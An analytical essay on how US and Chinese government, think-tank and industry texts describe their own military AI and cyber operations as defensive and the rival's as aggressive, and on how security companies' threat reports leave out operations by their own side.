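# Double standards in national security writing on AI and cyber threats, and their effect on safety cooperation

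## What the double standard is and how to recognise it

Governments, armed forces and research institutes publish many strategies, laws, warnings, press statements and policy papers on military artificial intelligence (AI) and hacking between states. Critics often accuse them of applying a double standard by calling their own side's programmes defensive and a rival's similar programmes aggressive. The accusation comes up most between the United States and China, which would need at least some trust in each other before they could agree on limits to dangerous AI or check that the other side was keeping them.

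One pair of accusations shows the pattern. CISA (2024), the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency, warned that Volt Typhoon, its name for a hacking group it says China sponsors, was trying to pre-position itself on American networks. Pre-positioning here means gaining hidden access in peacetime in order to disrupt a network during a major crisis or war. *China rejects US cyber smear* (Feng, 2026) reports that Lin Jian, a spokesman for China's Foreign Ministry, made the same charge against the United States in August 2026. Lin said that the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence service, had attacked the centre that keeps China's standard time and had pre-positioned itself to disrupt it.

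So both governments use the same word for what the other does, but describe their own conduct differently. The U.S. Code's *Authorities concerning military cyber operations* provides for clandestine operations "to defend the United States and its allies", including for "preparation of the environment" when no hostilities are under way. Buchanan and Cunningham (2020), in *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield*, quote the Pentagon's 2010 definition of that phrase for computer networks, which covers finding a system's weak points and securing future access or control "during anticipated hostilities". That is hard to distinguish from what CISA accuses Volt Typhoon of doing. Lin did not use any term for Chinese operations and said that China "firmly opposes hacking".

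### Self-exemption and asymmetric blame

The double standard involves two habits, and a writer can show one without the other. Self-exemption means condemning a rival's acts under a label but not applying that label to similar acts by one's own side. Asymmetric blame means attributing a rival's act to aggressive aims but a similar act by one's own side to circumstances or need.

The clearest case of self-exemption is the US government's definition of "malicious cyber activity". It appears in *U.S. Cyber Operations Policy*, a secret directive that President Obama signed in 2012 and the NSA contractor Edward Snowden later leaked. *U.S. Cyber Operations Policy* defines the term as attempts to undermine the confidentiality, integrity or availability of computers and networks, except those "authorized by or in accordance with U.S. law". NIST, the US standards agency, uses the same wording in its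 public glossary entry *malicious cyber activity*. The definition does not depend on purpose, so a Chinese intrusion to get warning of an American attack would count as malicious, while a lawfully approved American operation to wreck a Chinese power station would not.

The definition can be read innocently. People who write rules for US agencies need a term for what those agencies defend against, and it has to exclude police work and hired security testers. The same document also openly gives "offensive" operations their own category and directs the government to identify potential targets for them. It offers no theory about why China or anyone else hacks, so the definition is a case of self-exemption without asymmetric blame.

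An old example shows the reverse better than any recent one. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, quotes a British army memo of 1903 about railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. If Britain built a line to Seistan and Russia did nothing, Britain would gain "a considerable defensive advantage". If Russia built one and Britain did nothing, Russia would gain a considerable *offensive* advantage. The memo lists both railways together, at the same "considerable financial cost", and only the purpose it gives them depends on who builds them. Jervis also noticed that the memo's author never considered the option of neither side building.

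An exchange in March 2026 shows something of both habits. The Pentagon was reportedly discussing AI tools with leading companies. OODA Loop's *Pentagon moves to build AI tools for China cyber operations* describes their purpose as automated reconnaissance of China's power grids and other sensitive networks. A person familiar with the Pentagon's position admitted the activity but blamed China for it, calling it "a response to what's coming out of China". A Chinese television reporter read that remark out at a briefing, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs in *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the U.S. Using AI to Empower Cyberattacks* (2026). The spokesperson, Mao Ning, replied that the United States had long been the leading source of instability in cyberspace, while China would simply protect itself. Xinhua's headline was *China will ensure its cyber security with all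 measures necessary* (2026), but she did not specify the measures.

### Who did it, and why

The word "attribution" causes confusion in this field because two disciplines use it differently. Cyber attribution means identifying who carried out an operation, from technical evidence, intelligence or public accusation. Motive attribution, a term from psychology, means inferring why someone acted.

Governments argue about both who carried out an intrusion and why, often at the same time. *China rejects US hacking claims* (CNA, 2026) reports that in August 2026 US law enforcement disrupted internet domains that it said Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used. Lin replied that the American statement lacked evidence, a dispute about who was responsible. CISA's warning also makes a claim about motive, that the intruders want the option of sabotage in a crisis. An investigator can be right about who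 the intruders are and wrong about their motive, because malicious code and rented servers may lead back to an operator but are much weaker evidence of what the operator's superiors intend.

When there is little evidence of motive, people make assumptions about it. *Perceiving a Competitor* (Abbe, 2026), a monograph for the US Army War College, reviews research on the tendency to explain ambiguous behaviour by the actor's character and neglect the situation. It reports that American observers tend to do this by default, while East Asian observers consider a wider range of explanations. Whether officials judge rival states the same way is a question for the experiments on judging rivals. People can also make the opposite mistake of judging a rival too charitably, which has done more harm at least once. Jervis points out that British leaders in the 1930s, with the origins of the First World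 War in mind, thought Hitler had limited and legitimate grievances.

### The security dilemma

Even fair-minded officials can misread another state's motives because of the security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make another state less safe and prompt a response. This is common between countries but rare within them, where a householder can put bars on the windows without alarming the neighbours. Britain, for example, needed a navy that could keep its shipping lanes open, but any navy able to do that could also raid other countries' coasts and cut off their trade.

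The dilemma is worst when leaders do not know they are in it. Jervis explains that leaders who only want to keep what they have assume that their rival knows this. When they arm, the rival takes fright and either arms or protests. The leaders are sure that they have threatened nobody, so they conclude that the rival must be planning aggression. The result is asymmetric blame, even though everyone may be sincere. At a 1949 Senate hearing on the NATO treaty, for example, Secretary of State Dean Acheson said that any nation claiming the treaty was directed against it should remember the biblical line about the guilty who flee when no man pursues. By that logic, a Soviet objection to the treaty was itself proof of bad intent.

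Jervis uses Rousseau's stag hunt to show the harm such a misreading can do. If all the hunters hold their posts, they catch a stag, the best result for everyone. If one runs off after a rabbit, he gets the rabbit and whoever stayed behind gets nothing. Staying makes sense only if the others will probably stay too, and how likely that must be depends on how the outcomes are scored. Suppose there are two hunters, and each scores 4 for the stag, 3 for a rabbit caught while the other waits, 2 for a rabbit when both give chase, and 1 for waiting alone. If *p* is the chance that the other hunter stays, staying is worth 4*p* + (1 − *p*) and leaving is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), so staying is better when *p* is above one half. If a hunter who waits alone starves, and that outcome scores −5, *p* must be above seven-eighths.

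Calling a rival aggressive implies a low estimate of *p*, the probability that it will cooperate. That estimate can prevent an agreement both sides want, especially where being cheated would be disastrous. But this can happen only if both sides prefer mutual restraint to exploiting the other's restraint. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each side would rather exploit, so a player who meets the other only once should defect whatever he believes the other will do. If the contest over military AI is of that kind, kinder language will not help much.

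### Why hacking and AI blur defence and attack

Jervis argues that the security dilemma nearly disappears when defensive weapons look different from offensive ones, because peaceful states can then recognise each other. Diplomats between the wars debated at length whether the two could be told apart. The Spanish delegate Salvador de Madariaga thought that a weapon was offensive or defensive "according to which end of it you are looking at". Sir John Simon, the British foreign secretary, answered that some cases were clear even if no fine line could be drawn. Jervis leans towards Simon, because forts cannot be used to invade and weapons that depend on surprise are almost always for attack.

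Hidden access to a foreign network does badly on both counts, since it sits on the other side's territory and works only while it stays secret. Yet it also has defensive uses, which is the core of the argument in *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* (Buchanan, 2017). A state that wants the ability to do serious, targeted damage must break in long beforehand to study the target and tailor its code. But a state that wants only to defend itself also has reason to break in, to see what its rival is preparing. Any intrusion into an important network is threatening to its owner, because access gained for one purpose can be used for another.

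Buchanan's best example comes from the Snowden documents. NSA defenders asked the agency's own hackers for help against a Chinese hacking group code-named BYZANTINE CANDOR. According to Buchanan, the NSA hackers broke into five computers the group worked from and took its source code, its new tools and information on future targets, including biographies of senior White House officials. All of this helped protect American networks, and the defensive motive looks genuine. But to the Chinese, this was a foreign intelligence service inside their machines. Buchanan notes that the wiping attacks on Sony and the oil company Aramco needed no more access than a defensive intrusion like this one, and in some cases less.

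Buchanan and Cunningham find that the victim of an intrusion often cannot tell spying from preparation for attack. One clue is the target, since an intruder in an industrial control system is more likely to be preparing sabotage than collecting secrets. But an intruder's purpose can change during an operation, and some evidence suggests that the operation behind Ukraine's 2015 blackout started as espionage. Most studies find little correlation between cyber attacks and escalation, but Buchanan and Cunningham conclude that the risk of escalation in a future US–China crisis "cannot be dismissed". They concede that others could read their evidence the other way.

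AI makes offence and defence harder to tell apart. A program that finds flaws in a power grid's software can help an engineer fix them or an intruder exploit them. The reported Pentagon plan concerns tools of this type. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) reviews thousands of requests for proposals that the People's Liberation Army published in 2023 and 2024, in fields that include cyber, surveillance and targeting. A purchase order for a dual-use tool is weak evidence of how it will be used. Work on a network with its owner's consent is still defence. This is one of Simon's clear cases, and the 2012 directive relied on it.

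### The mirror image

If each side reasons as Acheson did, the two should end up with much the same picture of each other. The American social psychologist Urie Bronfenbrenner, who spoke Russian, reported exactly that in 1961 after visiting the Soviet Union. The Russians' distorted picture of America, he wrote, was "curiously similar to our view of them", and he called this a mirror image. Abbe sees it again today: American and Chinese officials describe each other's actions as expansionist, escalatory and revisionist. The reflection is not perfect. By her account Chinese observers have the more negative view, though American opinion may be catching up. (Intelligence analysts also speak of mirror-imaging when they mean almost the reverse, the mistake of supposing that a rival thinks as they do. The title of Baroch's *The Mirror-Image Fallacy* (1982) belongs to that usage.)

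The fact that the United States and China view each other in similar ways does not prove that both views are false. Van Jackson, a former Pentagon strategist, writes in *How to Disrupt Feedback Loops of War in Beijing and Washington* (Security in Context, 2023) that he worries about whether either country's intentions are defensive. He still wants American officials to ask how each of their own moves contributes to China's view of them, and how far each Chinese move is a response to something the United States did.

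### The matched comparison

Something is needed, then, to tell a double standard from an accurate description of two different things. The test is a matched comparison: find two acts with the same target, method and effect, one by each side, and see whether the labels differ. The description has to come before the label. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, in *Why a Common Lexicon for Cyber Operations Matters*, recommends dropping "offensive" and "defensive" from definitions of cyber operations altogether, because the words set off unproductive arguments about where one ends and the other begins. Applied to the opening pair, the test looks like this:

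| | Access the US says China has | Access China says the US has |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Critical infrastructure networks | National Time Service Center |
| Method | Hidden presence, using the network's own tools | Infiltration by the NSA |
| Effect feared | Disruption or destruction in a crisis or war | Large-scale sabotage in the future |
| Accuser's term | Pre-positioning | Pre-positioning |
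| Accused side's terms for its own conduct | Opposing hacking | Preparation of the environment; defending the United States |

The match is good but rough. It is also weaker for pairing two accusations rather than two established acts, and the evidence behind individual cyber disputes varies a lot. Lin himself told Washington to "abandon double standards", according to Global Times' *US statement lacks factual evidence and turns facts on their head* (2026). The phrase is thus already used to attack opponents in the dispute, and it deserves some suspicion whoever uses it.

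Using different labels for two acts is a double standard only if the acts are alike. Before the First World War, the British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, argued that a superior German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain, while no British naval victory could bring Britain nearer to Berlin. If the fleets' effects did differ in this way, different words for them were justified. Jervis judged the British position only half correct, because German colonies and trade were vulnerable to the Royal Navy, which the Germans knew and the British tended to forget.

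The comparison deliberately leaves out motive, because motive is usually what the label asserts. A difference in motive can justify different labels, since a burglar and a locksmith may own the same tools. But whoever applies the harsher label should provide evidence of the motive beyond the act itself, such as a record of past conduct.

A double standard harms cooperation on AI safety through a series of steps. Officials write it into strategies and laws. Agencies and companies repeat it in threat reports, their public accounts of hostile activity, and governments then fight over particular cases. Readers form beliefs about the rival's aims, and those beliefs affect how a government that would have to open itself to inspection judges proposals for verification, meaning checks that each side is keeping an agreement. The double standard reaches the talks themselves only after that. Any of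 these steps may be weak. For example, officials may discount what both governments publish, or they may think the worst of a rival and negotiate anyway because they fear an accident more.

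## How each side's texts describe its own and its rival's military AI

The United States and China both had defensive names for offensive operations well before AI became a military priority. In its 2018 cyber strategy, the Pentagon promised to "defend forward", which means disrupting hostile activity at its source, usually a network abroad. That year US Cyber Command, which runs the US military's online operations, used "persistent engagement" to mean staying in constant contact with adversaries instead of waiting for them to strike. China's term is "active defence", a doctrine from Mao's time that combines a defensive strategy with offensive action in individual campaigns and battles.

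All three terms make sense, since a force that only waits to be attacked tends to lose. But they could apply to any country. When the NSA broke into the systems of the Chinese hackers it called BYZANTINE CANDOR, it was defending forward before the phrase existed, and a Chinese team that did the same to the NSA could use the phrase just as well.

### American documents

American officials used the language of dominance, not defense, in their main 2026 document on military AI. The *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (2026), a memorandum of 9 January from the Pentagon under its new name, has the heading "Accelerating America's Military AI Dominance". GovCIO's *Hegseth Unveils 'Wartime Footing' for Military AI in Strategy Document* quotes it as saying "This transformation is a race" and that the purpose is to make American troops "more lethal and efficient". The Department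 of the Air Force's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* likewise presents AI as essential to "the air and space dominance our nation expects and deserves".

The US Department of War's *2026 National Defense Strategy* (2026) followed two weeks later. It says the American goal is to stop anyone, China included, from dominating the United States or its allies, and "not to dominate China", nor to "strangle or humiliate" it. These statements are compatible if dominance in a technology differs from dominance over a country. Yet the strategy also promises to restore "American military dominance" in the Western Hemisphere, while it treats Chinese dominance of the Indo-Pacific as a danger because China could then veto American access to the region's markets. The strategy thus exempts the United States from a standard it applies to China, but it is unusually frank about doing so. It dismisses the rules-based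 international order as a "cloud-castle" abstraction and announces that it puts American interests first, so it hardly claims to hold both countries to one rule.

The strategy's treatment of long-range weapons is a better match. Its chapter on threats covers China's "historic military buildup", which includes forces that can reach targets far beyond the Western Pacific. The strategy presents the American ability to carry out "devastating strikes" anywhere in the world as a source of "flexibility and agility" for the president. Even so, the department accuses China more of growing strong than of planning aggression. Bloomberg Government's *US Defense Strategy Downplays Threat of Confrontation With China* (2026) calls the tone softer than in earlier years. The strategy barely mentions AI. DefenseScoop (2026) found the word "technology" only in the one sentence that mentions AI, compared with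 more than 70 references to technology in the 2022 strategy.

An earlier American text, the 2021 report of the National Security Commission on AI, ties the country's own build-up more closely to China. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, chaired the commission. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* quotes its warning that "China's plans, resources and progress should concern all Americans". The commission also wanted the Pentagon to spend five times as much on AI. The increase it wanted was a response to Chinese progress, though warning about China's capabilities is much milder than accusing China of aggression.

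### Chinese documents

Chinese officials describe almost everything their own forces do in defensive terms. The white paper *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (State Council Information Office, 2025) calls national defence policy "defensive in nature" and commits China to "striking only after being attacked", which is close to the traditional formula for active defence. It also states that a stronger Chinese military "always adds strength to the world's peaceful forces", which implies that no Chinese build-up of any size could threaten anyone.

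China's white paper describes the other side's conduct differently from its own. It places much of the blame on "a certain country", which the University of Technology Sydney (UTS 2025) identifies as the United States. It says this country "seeks absolute strategic superiority" and "stubbornly" keeps a massive nuclear stockpile, whereas nuclear threats and blackmail "compelled" China to build its own bomb. This wording blames one country for its arsenal and excuses the other, whether or not the difference between the two arsenals justifies this. The white paper does name the United States in a comparison of defence budgets, which presents China as the modest spender. On space, it says China opposes "offensive space military policies" and is developing an Aerospace Force to safeguard its own assets.

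The office writes that China "does not and will not engage in any AI arms race". In the same sentence, it says China is advancing its "military intelligence", meaning its armed forces' use of AI, in line with "global military revolution trends" and its defence needs. Most people would call it an arms race when a country arms in step with global trends while its rival does the same.

### One kind of system, two descriptions

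The two governments' passages on putting AI into fighting forces can go side by side:

| | US Department of War | China's State Council Information Office |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | The US military | The Chinese military |
| Act | Integrating AI into its fighting forces | Advancing "military intelligence" and building modern forces |
| Stated motive | Extending a lead over adversaries; lethality | Global military trends; the needs of national defence |
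| Label | "Race"; "dominance" | No "AI arms race" |

These texts give opposite labels to similar acts, but each government is describing itself. A double standard also depends on how a government describes its rival. On 11 March 2026, Jiang Bin, a Chinese defence spokesman, answered a reporter's question about American use of AI in operations against Venezuela and Iran. China's Ministry of National Defense gives his answer in Chinese and English in *人工智能军事应用应坚持由人主导、防止失控* (roughly, "humans must stay in charge of military AI and keep it from running out of control"). Jiang warned of algorithms with "the power to determine life and death" and said that the world of *The Terminator* could come true. He also opposed using AI to pursue "absolute military dominance". For "dominance", the Chinese version has *baquan*, which usually means "hegemony" and is a stock term of condemnation in Chinese diplomacy.

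The Pentagon itself described its aim as "dominance", the motive Jiang attributed to it. His answer, reported in Xinhua's *'Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications'* (2026), omits China's own military AI programme and presents China only as a defender of the principle he announced, which gave the article its headline. Morris, Gao and Cheng (2026), in *PLA Watch #18*, call the criticism "ultimately hypocritical" because the People's Liberation Army (PLA) is itself preparing for what it calls "intelligentized" warfare. PLA commentators want AI to help commanders observe, decide and act faster than an enemy can.

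The charge of hypocrisy is fair regarding Jiang's silence but weaker regarding the principle of human control, since Morris and colleagues also find that PLA writers consistently call for such control. Some of these writers warn of a "Tacitus Trap", in which repeated errors by an AI system destroy trust in its advice and weaken the commander's authority.

One coded pair proves little, and a pair on cyber forces gives a different result. In it, the two governments describe themselves in almost the same way. The American strategy promises stronger cyber defences, then "other options to deter or degrade cyber threats". The Chinese white paper promises stronger defences, better warning and emergency response, then deterrence and a "greater cyber counterbalance ability". Both list protective measures and end with a vague phrase that leaves room for attack.

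How the two sides appear to view drone swarms depends heavily on which passages one compares. China's white paper describes swarms as a feature of "recent regional conflicts" that worries the international community. The Pentagon has a project called Swarm Forge, and Shephard Media's *US pledges to become "AI-first warfighting force"* quotes its aim of finding "novel ways of fighting with and against AI-enabled capabilities". The white paper is written for diplomats, while the Pentagon text instructs the military, so this contrast alone does not show that China regards swarms as a danger and the United States regards them as an opportunity.

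Newspaper commentary goes further than either government. Global Times' *What is behind the rise of 'China AI threat' narrative* (2025), which is a single opinion column by a senior editor at the *People's Daily* and not doctrine, calls China "clearly a defensive power". The editor writes that China uses AI for healthcare, supply chains and self-driving cars, while Americans are obsessed with who might challenge them in war, and that this obsession "reveals the US' own aggressive intentions". This is Acheson's argument about Soviet protests applied to the US, with American fear taken as the sign of guilt.

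### What Chinese specialists write about the United States

Quotations can show that a label is used, but not how common it is. The nearest thing to a count on the Chinese side is Zeng's *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI*, which covers every article in China's largest academic database with both "intelligent" and "military" in its title. The 140 articles date from 1988 to 2022 and total over 800,000 characters. Their authors were mainly military officers, defence engineers, policy analysts and academics. Zeng reviewed each article and used text-analysis software to count words and find which ones appeared most often next to the name of the United States.

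Ninety articles, or 64.2%, mentioned the United States. Its name occurred more often than those of all other countries combined, including Russia, Japan, Britain and Israel. The words that most often accompanied it were fairly mundane, such as "research", "navy", "publishes" and "proposes".

Zeng concludes that American progress made these authors anxious and that they wanted to copy it. The first article, in 1988, called for "some sense of urgency" about American decision-support software, but little followed until 2015. In late 2014 the Pentagon announced its Third Offset strategy, which many Chinese strategists took as a plan to use AI to stay ahead of China and Russia. In 2016 Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat a leading human player at the board game Go. Hu Xiaofeng of the PLA National Defence University wrote that an army could make up for late mechanisation by updating its equipment,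 but that an army that fell behind in AI "may never catch up", because a war might not leave it time.

Wang Li, of the state-owned China Electronics Technology Group, concluded that being backward "means being under the control of others". Li Hao and Du Yanbo, by contrast, warned that hasty adoption of AI could bring the PLA "inefficiency, confusion, and disorder", but Zeng found few such warnings.

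The specialists mostly treat the United States as a competitor to learn from, while the government, writing for foreigners in the white paper, treats it as the culprit. Zeng's sources were all public, and Zeng says they offer insight into the military's official position but don't represent it.

The study does not show how common the double standard is, because Zeng did not code whether authors called American AI aggressive or Chinese AI defensive. The word counts measure only how much attention a topic received. Zeng's findings of anxiety and emulation come from reading particular passages, and there is no matching sample of American articles. Wang writes that the United States wants to "widen the gap" and that China urgently needs to catch up. He is explaining his own side's build-up by need, which is half of asymmetric blame. Zeng does not report how many of the other authors do this.

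### The race story in English

Researchers have done more counting of English-language texts, but they counted talk of a race. In *Mainframes*, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, searched more than 4,000 articles on AI from 2012 to 2019 for language that presents its development as a contest. The articles came from Reuters, *Defense One* and *Foreign Affairs*. The number that used this competition frame kept growing, but their share of all articles on AI peaked in 2015. Most used the frame to explain the state of the world, while others criticised it or used it to argue for a change of course. In the United States, the people who most often used it to argue for change came from the technology industry, the Senate and the Department of Defense.

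The second study by CSET was much larger. It covered more than seven million articles from 2012 to 2020 and compared four frames: competition, killer robots, an economic gold rush and a world without work. More than 95% of the articles used none of these frames, and many of those were plain financial reporting. Among the rest, competition was the most common frame, and in 2020 it occurred about as often as the other three together. Specialist foreign-policy outlets had grown more varied in how they wrote about AI, while outlets for general readers had converged on competition.

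These figures are now historical, since they predate ChatGPT and the 2022 US restrictions on sales of advanced chips to China. They also bear on the double standard only indirectly, because a text can say that China and the United States are in a race without accusing either of anything.

"Cold war" is a more loaded term. *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative*, by He and Heeks, argues that it turns competition into a matter of national security and brings in military ideas and images. The paper reviews 62 academic publications that discuss an "AI cold war", along with prominent policy documents. Some of the writers reviewed accept the idea, citing military investment in both countries and the fact that most AI has both civilian and military uses. Critics reply that it exaggerates Chinese capabilities, serves American technology companies, and encourages each government to arm because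 the other is doing so.

The search by He and Heeks would have missed anyone who avoided the phrase, and they sorted the arguments into themes using their own judgement, so their review maps the arguments without measuring how widely people hold them. The charge of exaggeration has also weakened with time. Some of the critics relied on patent and company data from 2020, and He and Heeks note that early in 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model on a par with some leading American ones.

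McInerney (2024), quoted by He and Heeks, argues that arms-race rhetoric draws on older anti-Asian racism to portray China as a "civilizational threat". She finds parallels in the 1980s, when Americans feared Japan's economic and technological power and anti-Asian violence rose. The comparison has some force because Japan was an American ally, which makes hostility on that scale hard to explain by military rivalry alone. But she is interpreting selected texts, and racism cannot be the whole explanation. Americans also overestimated Soviet technology, fearing a "bomber gap" and then a "missile gap" that did not exist, and Chinese officials use similar language about the United States.

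The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, by Paul Triolo, describes a change in Washington that resembles self-exemption more closely. He writes that officials worried about the misuse of advanced AI in general in 2021 and 2022, then narrowed their concern to China as an authoritarian state that might misuse it. If Triolo is right, a concern that had covered misuse by anyone came to cover only misuse by China.

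### Who gains from the story

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh made the best-known case against the race narrative in a 2025 paper, *The Most Dangerous Fiction*. In 2026 he and three co-authors published a study of how technology companies have used the narrative to get the policies they want. One co-author set out the argument in Transformer, an online publication about AI policy. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, facing senators after the Cambridge Analytica data scandal, warned that restricting facial recognition would let Chinese companies get ahead. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website opposing SB 1047, a Californian bill to require safety tests. The website said the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI's submission on the Trump administration's AI plan mentions China more than 30 times and invokes it in every proposal, including one to relax copyright.

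In 2017, Sam Altman of OpenAI reportedly told US intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project", an effort to build artificial general intelligence, which would match people at most mental work. He reportedly also said that OpenAI needed billions from the government to keep up. One official decided that this was "just being used as a sales pitch".

Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for policy based on the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. He quotes OpenAI's warning about a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". OpenAI's submission also gives each side a moral label, contrasting AI "built on democratic principles" with the "autocratic, authoritarian" kind.

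Nearly all of this evidence consists of selected quotations. They show that companies used the story when they had something to gain, but a critic looking for such cases will find them, and the quotations don't show how often companies lobbied without mentioning China. The first CSET study gives some independent support, because it coded who used the frame to argue for change and found the technology industry near the top. It doesn't establish whether those speakers were sincere. Transformer concedes that some advocates are "true believers with legitimate concerns". It also discloses that its main funder, formerly called Open Philanthropy, is among the organisations that seem to have shaped the Biden administration's thinking about China.

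The companies also disagree with one another. Anthropic wants tighter controls on chip exports to China, while Nvidia, which makes the chips, says that America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world". Almost any lobbyist can use a story that supports both withholding chips and selling them. That is roughly the critics' point, but it also makes it harder to hold the industry responsible for any one policy.

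There is self-interest on the Chinese side too. Wang, who called for China to develop military AI vigorously, worked for a state-owned defence electronics company that could expect to benefit. Earlier work by Zeng, which He and Heeks cite, argued that the Chinese central government presents AI as a security matter to mobilise local governments, companies and intellectuals.

Those who describe a military AI race can cite what Chinese institutions write and buy, whatever motives lobbyists have for making the same claim. China's 2017 AI plan lists the "deep integration" of AI with national defence among its primary objectives and names command, decision-making and equipment as uses. The articles in Zeng's sample overwhelmingly urge action. Chinese military lawmakers and experts quoted by He and Heeks call such capabilities "a focal point in major power competition". The PLA's requests for proposals,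 which Probasco and colleagues reviewed, are stronger evidence than any of these texts, because an army usually issues tenders when it intends to buy.

The two sides are partly talking about different races. Transformer mainly disputes that China is racing to AGI. It notes that China's broad AI+ Initiative never mentions AGI, and that Beijing has made no concerted effort to centralise computing power, as a crash programme would require. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, likewise judge that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". The counterargument is strongest on military AI, where both countries plainly compete. PLA tenders are good evidence of that competition, but an American official would be wrong to cite them as proof that China is racing to superintelligence.

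Transformer traces American fears of losing an AI race to China's 2017 AI plan. Zeng traces that plan to two 2016 White House reports, which many Chinese strategists read as a sign that the United States was making AI a national strategy.

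## How threat reports leave out operations by one's own side

The public learns what state hackers have done mostly from private security companies, which publish threat reports about some of the intrusions they find. Maschmeyer, Deibert and Lindsay (2020), in *A tale of two cybers*, call these reports by far the largest source of data on cyber conflict, and often the only one. If companies report a rival's hacking more fully than their own side's, readers can get a badly lopsided picture even if every report is true.

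Before the public hears of an operation, a company has to detect it, work out who did it, and decide whether to publish and whom to name. Journalists then have to take an interest. An operation by the company's own side can fail to reach the public at any of these steps, sometimes because of loyalty and sometimes for more ordinary reasons.

### What a company can see

Companies find intruders mostly on their customers' networks. The NSA works mostly abroad, so an American company with mostly American customers will see plenty of Chinese and Russian hacking and little by its own government. Its reports can therefore leave out American operations without anyone hiding anything. Symantec, an American company, did publish evidence on the Equation Group, hackers whom researchers now widely link to the NSA, after finding the group's tools on its clients' networks. CyberScoop's *In the opaque world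 of government hacking, private firms grapple with allegiances* notes that Symantec had many clients in the Middle East.

*The CTI Echo Chamber* (Suarez-Roman, Marciori et al., 2026), a study of cyber threat intelligence (CTI), measured how incomplete each company's view is. It used a language model to extract the hackers, victims and motives from 13,308 reports published over two decades. For the 100 groups that appeared most often, even the best single source typically supplied less than 30% of the published details. On average, two companies' information overlapped by 1.3%.

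Their collection is also lopsided, as they acknowledge. Its sources are mostly Western, with 96% of the reports in English and 1% in Chinese. In every year from 2014 to 2025, the most-reported group was either a ransomware gang or one that researchers usually link to Russia, North Korea or China.

Companies also often do not know whose malware they have found. Sean Sullivan of the Finnish company F-Secure told CyberScoop that his company found a piece of Regin, a sophisticated spying program, only because it clashed with a Microsoft update on a customer's server. Many months passed before anyone connected it to a particular group of hackers. Sullivan thought that technical limits, not politics, determine how companies handle such cases.

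### Keeping quiet about "friendlies"

Other people in the industry describe decisions that were plainly political. Ronald Prins, who founded the Dutch company Fox-IT, said in 2014 that the company had held back what it knew about Regin because publishing might "interfere with NSA/GCHQ operations". (GCHQ is the NSA's British counterpart.) FireEye, an American company, would not expose certain activities of "friendlies", such as an American operation to spy on suspected terrorists. A former employee of CrowdStrike, another American company, told CyberScoop that the company never had an explicit rule but had decided years earlier not to be the first to blog about American or allied operations, because this was "not an advantageous thing to do".

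Security companies that leave out their own side's operations do so only in what they publish. Every company that answered CyberScoop's questions said it blocks malware regardless of who made it. McAfee, for example, took the technical clues from two reports by the Russian company Kaspersky on American operations and added them to its antivirus software without announcing the change. This protected McAfee's customers, but anyone who relied on its reports to learn who hacks whom would have missed both operations.

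Security companies may also warn governments before publishing a report. FireEye, McAfee and three other companies said they had told officials before publishing an important report on state hacking. A former American intelligence official said such warnings sometimes gave the agencies "more time to pull implants and take down infrastructure". The same official knew of no case in which the government had asked a company not to publish.

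Romanosky and Boudreaux (2021), in *Private-Sector Attribution of Cyber Incidents*, write that American threat intelligence companies avoid openly attributing operations to the US government. They cite a tracker run by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, which listed 22 incidents with the United States as at least a partial sponsor. They offer several possible explanations for this low number, so it does not prove that the companies stay silent. Romanosky, a former Pentagon official, said of the companies that "they politely move aside" in MIT Technology Review's *Google's top security teams unilaterally shut down a counterterrorism operation* (2021).

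Google's security teams exposed and thereby ended a nine-month hacking operation that exploited 11 powerful flaws in phones and computers. MIT Technology Review later revealed that the hackers worked for a Western government and were pursuing terrorists, which Google had not disclosed. Google's own account described very skilled hackers but gave readers no reason to connect them with the West.

The naming was uneven again in March 2026, when Google described Coruna, a kit for breaking into iPhones. According to Securelist's *Coruna*, Kaspersky's analysis of the kit, Google traced its first known use to a customer of a surveillance company that it did not name. But PC Gamer's *iOS exploit kit Coruna may have begun life as iPhone hacking tools* reports that Google said a later user, a criminal group, operated from China. The security company iVerify published its own findings on the same day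 and said it had "some evidence" that Coruna was a leaked US government tool, according to CyberScoop. Google may have been less sure about where the kit came from than about who used it later.

Business interests can also keep a rival state's name out of a report. In early 2026 the American company Palo Alto Networks published a report on a hacking campaign without publicly blaming China, although outside researchers told Claims Journal (2026) that they had linked similar activity to Chinese state espionage. Palo Alto has five offices in China, and The Strategist's *If we can't name China's cyberattacks, we lose trust in ourselves* cites reports that the company feared retaliation against itself or its clients. The article calls for a "patriotic partnership" between Western governments and industry. Such a partnership would probably lead companies to name more Chinese operations, but it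 would also give them even less reason to expose Western ones.

### Fewer reports on Western hackers

These cases come from interviews and news stories, so they can't show how common the practice is or whether it has grown. In *The rise of responsible behavior*, Yoffe, Matania and Sommer (2025) analyzed threat reports from 2010 to 2022 statistically and examined selected cases more closely. They found that Western companies' reports on Western hackers became fewer and less detailed over the period.

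Yoffe and colleagues explain the decline by a change in how companies decide what to publish. In an early "Age of Innocence", companies published mainly for business reasons. Symantec released its report on Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iran's nuclear plant at Natanz, during this period, in 2010. Symantec blamed no government but wrote that few attackers could have built it. Most experts now believe that the United States and Israel did. Since then, geopolitics has increasingly influenced companies' decisions. In *Politics and Company norms in the Global Cyber Arena*, Yoffe describes companies balancing profit against national security and human rights.

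Yoffe and colleagues call it "responsible behavior" when companies keep quiet about their own side's operations, but they also conclude that this silence distorts public understanding of cyber conflict. The term is generous, since few Western readers would use it for a Chinese company that kept quiet about the PLA's hackers.

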